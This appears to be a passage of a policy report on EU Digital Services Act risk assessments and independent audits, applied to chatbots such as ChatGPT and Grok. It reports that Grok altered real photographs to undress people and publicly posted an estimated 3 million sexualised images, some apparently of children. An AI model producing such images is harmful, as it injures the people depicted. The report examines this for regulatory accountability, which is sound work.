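OpenAI cannot know whether an update will have a critical impact until it has tested the model, and that testing is already a good part of the assessment. The same is true when it rewrites the hidden instructions. An assessment on the scale of the yearly one would be unworkable for each edit. A provider would therefore need a fixed set of quick tests and a threshold above which it carries out the full assessment, but the Act prescribes neither.

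Common Sense Media reports that in May 2026 Google put its more advanced models into the search box and called the change its "biggest upgrade in over 25 years". After describing it that way in public, Google would struggle to convince the Commission that the same change, once available in the EU, was too minor to assess.

### Grok on X

The Commission is investigating whether X met both the yearly duty and the pre-launch duty for Grok, the chatbot built into X. Since 2024 X has let users generate text and images with Grok and ask it for context on posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). On 29 December 2025 X added a feature for altering real photographs, which could undress people or put them in sexual poses. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on 14 January, according to The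 Independent. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after these changes, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

To estimate how many sexualised images Grok had produced, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X over 11 days. It classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Center counted 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, or about 3.0 million when scaled up to all the images, according to its table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports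 that 101 of the sampled images appeared to show children, which corresponds to about 23,000 in total.

With a random sample this large, chance has little effect on the main figure. The 95% margin of error is about 30,000 images. The range for images of children is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The classification is a bigger source of uncertainty. The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or at least 41% of posts. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the newspaper counted only images of women and covered a slightly different period, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the definition. The Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. A sexualised image is not always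 illegal, so the 3.0 million is not a count of illegal images.

*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate study by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, reports similar findings. It analysed over 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Using a Google model, it estimated that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. It also found illegal Nazi and ISIS material. Even 2% would be far too high for X to dismiss the images as isolated bad outputs, and because Grok posted them publicly, there is no need to decide whether a private answer counts as dissemination.

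The European Commission opened its investigation into X's deployment of Grok on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being from deploying Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X carried out and submitted an ad hoc assessment before launching Grok's functions. On the same day, the Commission extended an older investigation into X's recommendation algorithms. The Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026.

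X's yearly risk assessments help explain the Commission's suspicion. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds that none of the three mentioned Grok. The first dates from 2023, before the deployments that SCL describes, so the omission counts mainly against the 2024 and 2025 assessments. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) notes that X did call generative AI a significant source of risk, but without naming Grok.

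In its 2025 assessment, X (2025) lists posts, Community Notes, Spaces and other features, but not Grok. The company also writes that all products go through safety checks before launch and that it has a process for identifying features likely to have a critical impact. If X applied that process to the photo-editing feature in December, it should have a record of the result.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it in both cases. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, gives some support by calling generative AI bots "obviously" algorithmic systems. The argument is very strong for the Grok account that answers users in public on X. It is weaker for the separate app, which people can use without opening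 the social network, and X might reasonably leave the app out of its assessment.

Vergnolle also criticises how X rated the risk of child sexual abuse material. One of the reports calls the area "highly adversarial" but classes it as a "low risk item" because of X's controls. One control compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. This works against recirculated material, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint in the database. Her article overstates one number when it says that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 such images. The Center's figure is an estimate that could be too high or too low, and no authority has ruled on the legality of each image.

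X's position has changed slightly since then. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that X acknowledged in its 2026 assessment that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" easier to produce. But X mostly presented this as a risk from content made elsewhere. It described its risks similarly in 2025, when it wrote that "bad actors" misuse it as they misuse other social networks. In this case, users asked for the images, but X's own chatbot made and posted them.

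### What regulators and companies have written about generative AI

The Commission had been asking about generative AI for almost two years before it opened the Grok case. In March 2024 it sent questions to eight designated services, including X, about invented facts, deepfakes and the automated manipulation of voters. In May it sent Microsoft a binding request about Bing.

The Commission also published guidelines on elections in 2024 that include a section on generative AI. They recommend that services base generated answers about voting on official sources, warn users about possible errors and point them to the electoral authorities. They also recommend that providers have testers try to provoke harmful answers, and that they measure how accurate the answers to election questions are. A provider may use other measures if it can show that they work equally well. The guidelines are the closest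 thing to a standard for a chatbot under Article 35, but they cover only elections, which are part of one group of systemic risks.

National regulators can also bring problems to the Commission. In *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026), Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, referred a complaint from newspaper publishers about AI Overviews and AI Mode.

A broader standard might have come from the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators. Article 35(2) requires it to report every year on the most prominent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. Its first report appeared on 18 November 2025. The official announcement, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, lists generative AI among the key findings. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online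 platforms*, the 48-page report relies on data from the platforms and judges their risk management to be generally effective. That judgement carries limited weight because the platforms supplied the data.

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), which focuses on social media, finds that the first report inadequately addresses both the risks and the measures against them. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compares the providers' second round of assessments. One of its criteria is whether a company attributes election risks to the structure of its service or to misuse by others. The same distinction applies to X's account of synthetic images.

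In its second report, from July 2026, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) treats generative AI features inside designated services as a risk factor for minors and mentions concerns about the effect of chatbots on their mental well-being. The Board again describes what companies do without calling any of it good or best practice, and adds that nothing in the report is guidance on Articles 34 and 35. OpenAI can therefore use the report to identify risks it should consider, but not to determine how much mitigation is enough.

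According to Scott and Jahangir, most of the companies rated generative AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 assessments, while in 2026 they discuss it under all kinds of harm. Google added the risks of people using AI when thinking about suicide and of people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Both risks arise from conversation, and OpenAI would find it awkward to leave them out of an assessment of ChatGPT now that a competitor has included them.

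TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this covers all the synthetic videos on the platform. The labels work fairly well if TikTok missed 5 million videos, but not if it missed 200 million.

### What the Commission expects of a diligent assessment

Article 34 requires providers to assess their risks "diligently", and the Commission's findings on TikTok are the best indication so far of what that means. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it preliminarily found on 6 November 2026 that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole" effect of its main feed. The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. TikTok can still contest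 the findings.

TikTok had named some of these risks in its assessments, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. The Commission objected that the company had not analysed them properly. Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and examined around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the harm came from repetition. An official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm.

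Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, criticizes TikTok's 2025 assessment for putting repeated exposure, excessive use, dangerous challenges and other problems into one category and giving the whole category one set of ratings. TikTok rated the risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. A reader cannot tell from these ratings how likely the feed is to draw a 14-year-old into hundreds of videos about dieting.

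A more basic flaw is that the evidence for the lower rating does not show that TikTok's safeguards work. The main safeguard spaces out similar videos that do not break TikTok's rules, but TikTok cited the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. As Isola points out, those removals do not show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme. TikTok also counted how many people used its control tools, without showing that the tools changed what those people saw.

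The Commission raised a similar objection against Meta on 3 December 2026, also in preliminary findings. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said that Meta did not sufficiently assess specific scam tactics, such as advertisements with AI-generated images of public figures who seem to recommend an investment. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through four yearly assessments.

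By this reasoning, OpenAI could not give ChatGPT a single rating for "mental health risks" and support it with the number of messages a filter blocked. That number would not show how many harmful exchanges got through, or whether a long conversation harmed a distressed user even though each reply looked harmless by itself. OpenAI would have to examine whole conversations, assess minors and adults separately, and compare results with and without the safeguard.

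## What an audit must conclude, and what auditors have concluded so far

After OpenAI writes its risk assessment, an outside firm must judge whether the assessment satisfies Article 34. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires this audit and lists the opinions the firm can give. Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which the European Commission adopted in October 2023, adds definitions and methods.

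### The auditor and its access

The provider chooses and pays its auditor. Besides the limits on earlier work, length of service and fees, the firm must promise not to sell the provider other services on the audited matters for twelve months after the audit. The recitals of the Delegated Regulation count consultancy, training, software development and a one-off test of a moderation system as such services. Under the limit on earlier work, a firm that OpenAI paid to test ChatGPT's safety filters in autumn 2026 could not start auditing them the following spring. But a firm that audits the company's annual accounts may also audit its compliance with the Act.

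Auditors need technical competence and proven expertise in risk management. Several firms can share the work, in which case each must be independent, but they can meet the expertise requirements jointly. An accounting firm without language-model specialists could hire some as subcontractors.

Before the audit begins, the provider must give the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks and measurements it uses to monitor its compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms and how they interact. After that, the auditor can demand any data it needs, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, IT systems and testing environments. The provider must supply people to operate those environments and may not influence the choice of method. An auditor of ChatGPT could therefore ask for the hidden instructions, the filter settings and the logs that show when the software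 searched the web.

### How sure an auditor has to be

The auditor must reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance, which the Delegated Regulation defines as a high but not absolute level, based on sufficient and appropriate evidence, without giving a percentage. In its 2024 audit report on X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, FTI Consulting wrote that it understood the term as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that was adequate given the likely benefits. FTI said it used this wording because there was no other relevant definition, although the Delegated Regulation had contained one for months.

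Auditors plan their work around audit risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. It has three components:

- Inherent risk is the risk that the provider breaks the duty, given the nature of the service and of the duty.
- Control risk is the risk that the provider's own checks fail to prevent or correct a misstatement, meaning an error or omission in what it tells the auditor.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses such a misstatement.

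The Delegated Regulation gives no formula, but auditing textbooks commonly multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the provider's controls are worthless, control risk rises to 100%, and the auditor must collect considerably more evidence to bring detection risk down to 6.25%. The arithmetic shows why weak controls call for more testing, although nobody has measured these probabilities for a chatbot and auditors often use grades such as "high" and "low" instead.

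### Audit criteria, and when to test an algorithm

An audit criterion turns a duty into something the auditor can check. Article 10 of the Delegated Regulation requires the auditor to base these criteria on benchmarks supplied by the provider. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely manner, and Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that Facebook's benchmark for this is 72 hours. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would change its conclusion. It might tolerate late decisions on 2% of complaints, for instance, but not on 10%.

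For every duty, Article 10(5) requires the auditor at least to test the provider's internal controls and analyse other information that bears on compliance, including information about algorithms. The auditor has to test compliance directly only where it has "reasonable doubts" or thinks a test necessary. If a chatbot provider's controls include a weekly staff review of the safety filter, the auditor would always have to check whether those reviews take place, but might never have to test the filter by sending it a message.

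Reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism, from events during the audit, or from outside indications such as reports by the European Board for Digital Services. In its 2026 report, the Board treats generative AI features as a risk factor for minors, so ChatGPT's auditor would struggle to justify having no doubts about that risk.

The recitals go further than the article. Recital 30 says that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, and mentions adversarial testing, in which the tester tries to make the system fail. Recital 25, which names chat functions that run on large language models, says the auditor should first assess the provider's controls and use their strength to decide which tests to run. If the controls are weak, incomplete or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, such as studying logs and testing the system in a simulated environment.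 The Commission was therefore already considering chatbots in 2023, almost three years before it designated one. But recitals only help interpret rules and are not rules themselves, so an auditor that wants to avoid testing can point to the narrower wording of Article 10(5).

Article 13 lists what an auditor must examine in a risk assessment, including how the provider identified and rated each risk, whether it did so appropriately, which evidence it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also determine whether the provider correctly identified the new functions that needed an assessment before launch. Under Article 14, the auditor examines whether the provider's mitigation measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing how the provider addressed the risks before and after it introduced the measures. For example,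 if OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond better to suicidal users, the auditor would need some evidence from before the change.

### The possible opinions

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty. "Positive" means the provider complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks or suggests improvements. "Negative" means it did not comply.

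These conclusions determine the overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a provider that fails one duty out of seventy gets the same one as a provider that fails forty. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore much more informative.

An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance has to explain why. Auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion. Article 37 allows it but does not list the acceptable reasons.

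### A standard from accounting

The first round of audits mostly followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. FTI instead used guidelines from ISACA, an association of IT auditors. Solarova and colleagues describe five techniques that auditors working under ISAE 3000 adopted from financial auditing. The table gives examples of how each might work on a company's accounts and on a chatbot.

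| Technique | Company accounts | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection: examining records, code or settings | Read an invoice | Read the hidden instructions |
| Observation: watching someone carry out a procedure | Watch staff count the stock | Watch engineers approve a model update |
| Inquiry: asking people who know | Interview the finance director | Interview the safety team |
| Confirmation: getting evidence from a third party | Ask the bank for the balance | Ask a contractor for its test results |
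| Re-performance: carrying out the procedure again | Add up the column again | Repeat a test that the provider ran |

These techniques work well on a ledger because its entries don't change, so an auditor who adds up a column again should get the same total. With a chatbot, the four techniques that rely on documents and people mainly show what the provider intended. Re-performance comes closest to showing how the system behaves, but a chatbot's answers vary, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error.

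The system's own explanations may not help either. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who compared this explanation with TikTok's documentation could have found the two consistent and still been wrong about why the videos appeared.

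The think tank interface raised a related objection in its *Position Statement* before the rules were final. It complained that the draft seemed to borrow terms and concepts from fields unrelated to platform oversight.

### The first round, in 2024

Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of these audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* EY audited five of the eight social media platforms.

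Every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But Albert read all 19 reports and found that the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, were mostly "positive" or "positive with comments". Four services received disclaimers on these articles, and only X received negative conclusions. The auditors had largely checked whether the provider had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure.

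Their recommendations were also mostly about documents. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search advised clearer internal policies on when to assess a new function before launch. Albert notes that none of them named a function that should have been assessed, because that would have required them to decide what "critical impact" means. Bing already included Copilot by then, and its auditor's conclusion was "positive with comments". *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025) quotes a comment from that audit about a missing "formal mapping of risk mitigants to controls", which concerns documentation rather than Copilot's output.

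Some favourable conclusions were nearly negative. Wikipedia's auditor wrote that the shortcomings it saw under Article 35 might have been enough for a negative conclusion if the Commission had already established an audit practice.

The four services with disclaimers were AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was investigating over systemic risks. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook. It said it could not know whether its own evidence was sufficient, because the investigation might uncover significant evidence against the company. Albert traces the practice to a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes all three firms, and suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

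Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37, and he has a good case. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully, so a lack of access was not the reason. The possibility that somebody else knows more exists in every audit. A Commission investigation also looks like the sort of outside indication that should raise reasonable doubts, which under Article 10(5) call for more tests. Article 37 does leave it to the auditors to say when they are unable to conclude, but they would still need to explain why they could not test the service themselves.

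The practice also matters because the Commission has opened many investigations under the Act, 15 by January 2026. If it opened one into OpenAI's risk assessment in the summer of 2027, an auditor who followed the accounting firms' practice would give no conclusion on the most important part of ChatGPT's first audit.

### EY's reservation about algorithms

Holznagel notes that EY, near the front of its report on YouTube, says it examined only certain aspects of the algorithmic systems, as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance. EY gives no opinion, "nor any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of those systems. It explains that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry the biases of their programmers. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

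Holznagel calls this a white flag. He argues that the possibility of algorithms misbehaving is a reason to examine them. A milder reading is that EY vouches for compliance with the Act but not for the algorithm in general, much as a financial auditor vouches for a company's accounts but not for the quality of its business. EY did inspect some of YouTube's code to check that the main factors behind its recommendations matched the published description.

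The milder reading is hard to reconcile with Articles 34 and 35, because a provider complies with them only if it has dealt with the risks that its algorithms create. An auditor of a video platform could leave the algorithm aside and still examine uploads, complaints and advertisements, but a chatbot's algorithm writes nearly everything the user reads. An audit of ChatGPT with the same reservation would give no assurance about how the model works and would have little else to examine.

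### Four reports side by side

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors had checked the same duties on different platforms. They chose three duties that depend on algorithms and examined the 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in total. Two of the researchers read every report in full. The team then recorded the auditors' methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusions in a grid with one cell for each duty on each platform.

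| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not determine whether the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", without giving figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave a disclaimer on the general duty to protect minors |
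| Allow no advertising aimed at people through sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Pointed to advertisers' contractual responsibility for the data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

The first row shows the problem most clearly. EY checked whether YouTube's setting had an effect, but on Facebook and Instagram it checked only whether users could find the setting. A setting that did nothing would pass that second check as long as users could find it. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY's more confident statements about YouTube led to positive ones without any published figures. KPMG's candour may therefore have led to a worse result for TikTok.

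The study covers only four reports, three by EY and one by KPMG, so it cannot separate the auditor's influence from the platform's. The near-identical reports on Facebook and Instagram may partly reflect systems that the two services share. The researchers also had only the public versions, which leave out confidential annexes, and could not check what the auditors actually did. Still, the auditors' own descriptions show that they measured different things under the same duty. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that auditors also interpreted another duty, the labelling of influencers' paid posts, in different ways and judged all eight platforms compliant.

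### X and its two auditors

FTI gave conclusions on X's duties under Articles 34 and 35, which the accounting firms had declined to do for duties under investigation, even though the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. Two of its conclusions were negative. FTI found basic gaps in how X had examined the effect of its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data on systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI also objected that X had listed this policy only as a safeguard and had not considered that leaving the posts up might itself be a risk.

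FTI's team included a data scientist with experience of assessing machine-learning models, and its report describes some simple but useful tests. For example, X had said that its form for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI tried the form and found that it worked worldwide. The wider availability broke no rule, but interviews with X's staff might not have revealed that X's statement was wrong.

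X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. In its reply, X cited the open investigation, uncertainty about what the duties mean, and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the next audit, it hired BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including Article 34(1) and (2) and Article 35(1). It rates another 51 "positive" or "positive with comments". X reported that it had no occasion to apply the remaining 14 during the ten-month audit period, and BDO examined only how X had designed its procedures for them. One of the 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is hard to believe that a platform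 of X's size had no such user between August 2024 and June 2025, and the claim seems a natural one to test.

BDO called its overall opinion "negative" because of the ten gaps, and added that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". The Delegated Regulation allows a negative overall opinion only if the auditor has reached at least one negative conclusion, and BDO had reached none. EY faced the same situation with Facebook and Instagram in 2025 and gave no overall opinion, which seems closer to the rules.

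Albert sees the change of auditor as a sign that providers can replace an inconvenient firm with a more deferential one. The change alone is weak evidence, since the Act does not require a provider to keep its auditor and changing firms can protect independence. Stronger evidence is that X rejected the findings and then hired a firm whose industry group advises against giving conclusions in such cases. The independence rules do not prevent this, because they cover fees that depend on the result but not the prospect of losing next year's contract.

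The gap mattered in practice because X's 2025 risk assessment did not list Grok among the features it covered. An auditor examining compliance with Article 34(1) would have had to ask whether X had identified its risks properly, but BDO did not examine that provision because of an investigation that began in 2023. Half a year after the audited period ended, Grok was altering photographs of people to undress them.

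### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (January 2026) compared the 23 audits of the second round. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is partly reviewing its own work. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a "positive with comments" opinion, and Stripchat received the first fully positive one. The shares for the main duties on systemic risk were as follows.

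| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Examine their causes, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce them, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The few negative conclusions must concern services other than X, because BDO gave none on these articles. By contrast, 43% of the conclusions on Article 16(5) were negative. That article requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about a report of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. A more plausible explanation than better compliance is that auditors can see whether a notification is late, but have no agreed standard for judging whether a risk was assessed badly. It seems unlikely that providers are so much better at protecting elections and mental health than at sending notifications.

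Across all duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, which KPMG describes as steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, since providers had a year to fix what the first auditors found. But the second round included four new services, and X had replaced its first auditor, its harshest critic, with BDO. The percentages for positive, commented and negative conclusions also add up to 100, so they leave out every duty on which the auditor gave no conclusion.

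Audits lead to changes where the duty is specific. *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* (Broughton Micova, 2024) reports that LinkedIn promised to give users better information about removed posts after its auditor found fault with it. Meta added missing accuracy figures to its transparency reports before its first audit reports came out.

The third round of audits, in late 2026, also covers the EU's code of conduct on disinformation for the services that signed it, and auditors can draw on the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Some reports had not appeared by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that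 argument, which means it judged the substance of Pornhub's decision as well as how Pornhub documented it.

Auditors have published much less about generative AI. KPMG observes that the 2025 reports cover the impact of artificial intelligence, but it gives no example of an auditor testing what a generative feature produces. Scott and Jahangir's examples from 2026, such as the new risks Google identified involving chatbots and suicide, come from the companies' risk assessments, not from their auditors.

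### Substance or procedure

The dispute behind most of these results is whether an auditor must judge the risk assessment itself or only the way the provider carried it out. Holznagel argues that auditors must judge the assessment itself, because the wording of Article 37(1) requires them to assess compliance with the Act's obligations. Articles 34 and 35 oblige a provider to identify its risks diligently and to take effective measures. A company can hold every meeting and fill in every form but still overlook a serious risk or choose a measure that does not work, so an auditor who checks only the process does not know whether the company complied.

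In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk. Holznagel could not tell from the audit report whether EY had asked if those criteria and thresholds were the right ones, or had formed its own view of the risks.

The auditors' first reply is that they had no benchmarks for systemic risks. Sullivan, who heads an industry partnership on online safety, points out that auditors normally work with objective, independently drawn up criteria. The Commission declined to put any for systemic risks into the Delegated Regulation, despite warnings from companies, auditors and civil society. Without such criteria, two competent auditors could examine the same assessment and disagree.

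Auditors also say that interpreting the law is not their job. EY's contract with Meta rules out "opinions of legal interpretation", and BDO's report makes X responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks". Holznagel objects that an auditor who adopts the company's reading of the law is checking whether the company complies with its own reading. He thinks the provider's benchmarks mentioned in Article 10 cover ways of measuring, not the meaning of the duty.

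The Delegated Regulation supports the auditors more than Holznagel allows. Under Recital 16, the right conclusion is "positive with comments" when a provider is compliant "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider" but the auditor has remarks on those benchmarks. This is very close to what EY did. But Article 13 requires auditors to judge whether the assessment of each risk "was appropriate", and Article 14 whether measures are effective, and they cannot judge either by checking the paperwork. Only the articles are binding, so Holznagel has the stronger legal argument, though not by as much as he suggests.

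Liability is the auditors' most practical concern. A firm that approves a risk assessment may face claims if the Commission later fines the provider over that assessment. In its report, BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone but X. The worry is understandable, but it applies to every conclusion an auditor gives, and reasonable assurance is not a promise that the regulator will agree.

Without benchmarks, an auditor can hardly say how much election misinformation is too much, but it can still say that the evidence does not support a rating, as with TikTok's count of removed videos. Most of FTI's findings against X did not need benchmarks either, including that X could not produce an assessment and that nobody had considered the drawbacks of a policy. Albert classes these findings as procedural failures, which suggests that even the harshest audit so far did not assess whether X's measures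 worked.

Auditors will also have more Commission material to rely on in 2027 than they had in 2024. Recital 16 allows them to draw on the Commission's guidelines, decisions and enforcement actions. These now include the fines against Temu and AliExpress over poor risk assessments, and the election guidelines, which recommend measuring how accurate a chatbot's answers about voting are. If OpenAI's risk assessment contained no such measurement, its auditor could object on the basis of those guidelines.

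## Which duties can be tested on a chatbot, and with what evidence

Before measuring anything, an auditor has to know which duties it is testing. Article 37 extends the audit to every obligation in Chapter III of the Act, but much of that chapter does not apply to search engines.

### What binds a search engine

Each article in the final text of the Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) specifies the type of provider it applies to. Articles 11 to 15 contain the basic duties of every intermediary, so they bind OpenAI. Articles 16 to 18 apply only to hosting services and cover reports, removals and a duty to tell the authorities about suspected threats to someone's life. Articles 20 to 32 apply to online platforms, but the duty to publish user numbers also applies to search engines. Articles 34 to 42 apply to both designated platforms and designated search engines, apart from some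 details of the transparency reports.

If ChatGPT counts only as a search engine, its auditor can skip several things that an auditor of Instagram must check, including whether the interface manipulates users (Article 25), whether each advertisement is labelled (Article 26), and whether minors get a high level of privacy and safety (Article 28). Article 26 also bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. This ban may not cover a chatbot, even though people tell chatbots about their illnesses. EU data protection law still applies, but an auditor under the Digital Services Act does not check compliance with it.

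Article 34 fills part of the gap by requiring OpenAI to assess the risks to minors and the risks from its system for selecting advertisements. This duty is weaker than the ban in Article 26, which a single forbidden advertisement would breach, because the auditor has to judge whether the company assessed a risk well. Most auditors have so far avoided making this judgment.

The auditor cannot settle whether ChatGPT is also a host, or whether custom GPTs make part of it a platform. The auditor can at least list Articles 16 to 28 in its report and give a reason for each one it left out of the audit.

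An auditor should treat Articles 38 and 39 as binding on ChatGPT, despite a drafting problem. Both articles name search engines, but Article 3 defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform" and an advertisement as information "presented by an online platform". On a literal reading, a search engine that is not a platform has neither, so the articles would require nothing of it. That can hardly be the intention. A text from the Council of the European Union (2022), from shortly before the signature, named only platforms in Article 38. The published Act also names search engines there, so the addition looks deliberate.

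### The kinds of evidence

Suppose OpenAI wrote in its risk assessment that ChatGPT always searches the web before it answers a question about voting. An auditor with full access could check this in seven ways.

Documents and interviews would show that the company adopted such a rule, when, and who is responsible for it. Providers must keep the supporting documents of each risk assessment for at least three years, so the auditor can ask for the reasoning as well as the result. None of this proves that the software follows the rule. The most useful finding from a document review is often that a document is missing, as when X could not give FTI its assessment of data risks.

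The auditor can also inspect the interface by opening ChatGPT as a user would and looking for links to sources or for a particular setting. This shows whether the setting exists and how many clicks it takes to reach, but not whether it has any effect. That was the weakness of EY's check on Facebook.

Logs are automatic records of what the system did, such as when a message arrived, whether a search ran and which filter activated. They are the best evidence about real users. An auditor could use them to calculate how often the chatbot ran a search when people asked about voting last month. But someone first has to find those questions among millions of conversations, and the software that sorts them will miss some. Logs also don't show whether an answer was correct. Incident records, the company's files on known failures, are hard to interpret because a short list can mean either that little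 went wrong or that few people complained.

The configuration consists of the hidden instructions, the filter settings and the model version, and the change history dates every alteration. Together they show what was in force on any given day, which matters because the audit covers a whole period. For example, they might show that the instruction to search was missing from 3 March to 9 June. KPMG lacked this kind of evidence at TikTok, where it could not assess all the changes to the recommender systems. However, these records don't show whether the model followed its instructions, even when the instructions were correct.

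Developers usually test a model before they release it, and these evaluations can be far larger than an auditor could afford to run. The auditor should ask for the prompts, the grading rules and the full list of tests, including any the company did not cite, and then repeat some of the tests. Even an honest evaluation covers only what somebody chose to test, so five hundred English prompts about American elections are poor evidence of how the model handles elections in Cyprus.

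In a controlled experiment, the auditor changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. For example, the auditor could run identical prompts in a testing environment with and without the instruction that tells the chatbot to search. If the share of answers with a search rises from 60% to 97%, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the instruction caused it. This is the most direct evidence of whether a safeguard works. But the testing environment may differ from the live product, for instance because the test accounts have no memory of earlier chats. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect on the people who read the answers.

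An output test sends chosen prompts to the system and measures a property of the answers. For example, one answer given without a search would disprove a claim that the system always searches, but no number of answers with a search could prove it. The test also can't show how often real users encounter a failure, because the auditor chose the prompts, and it seldom reveals the cause.

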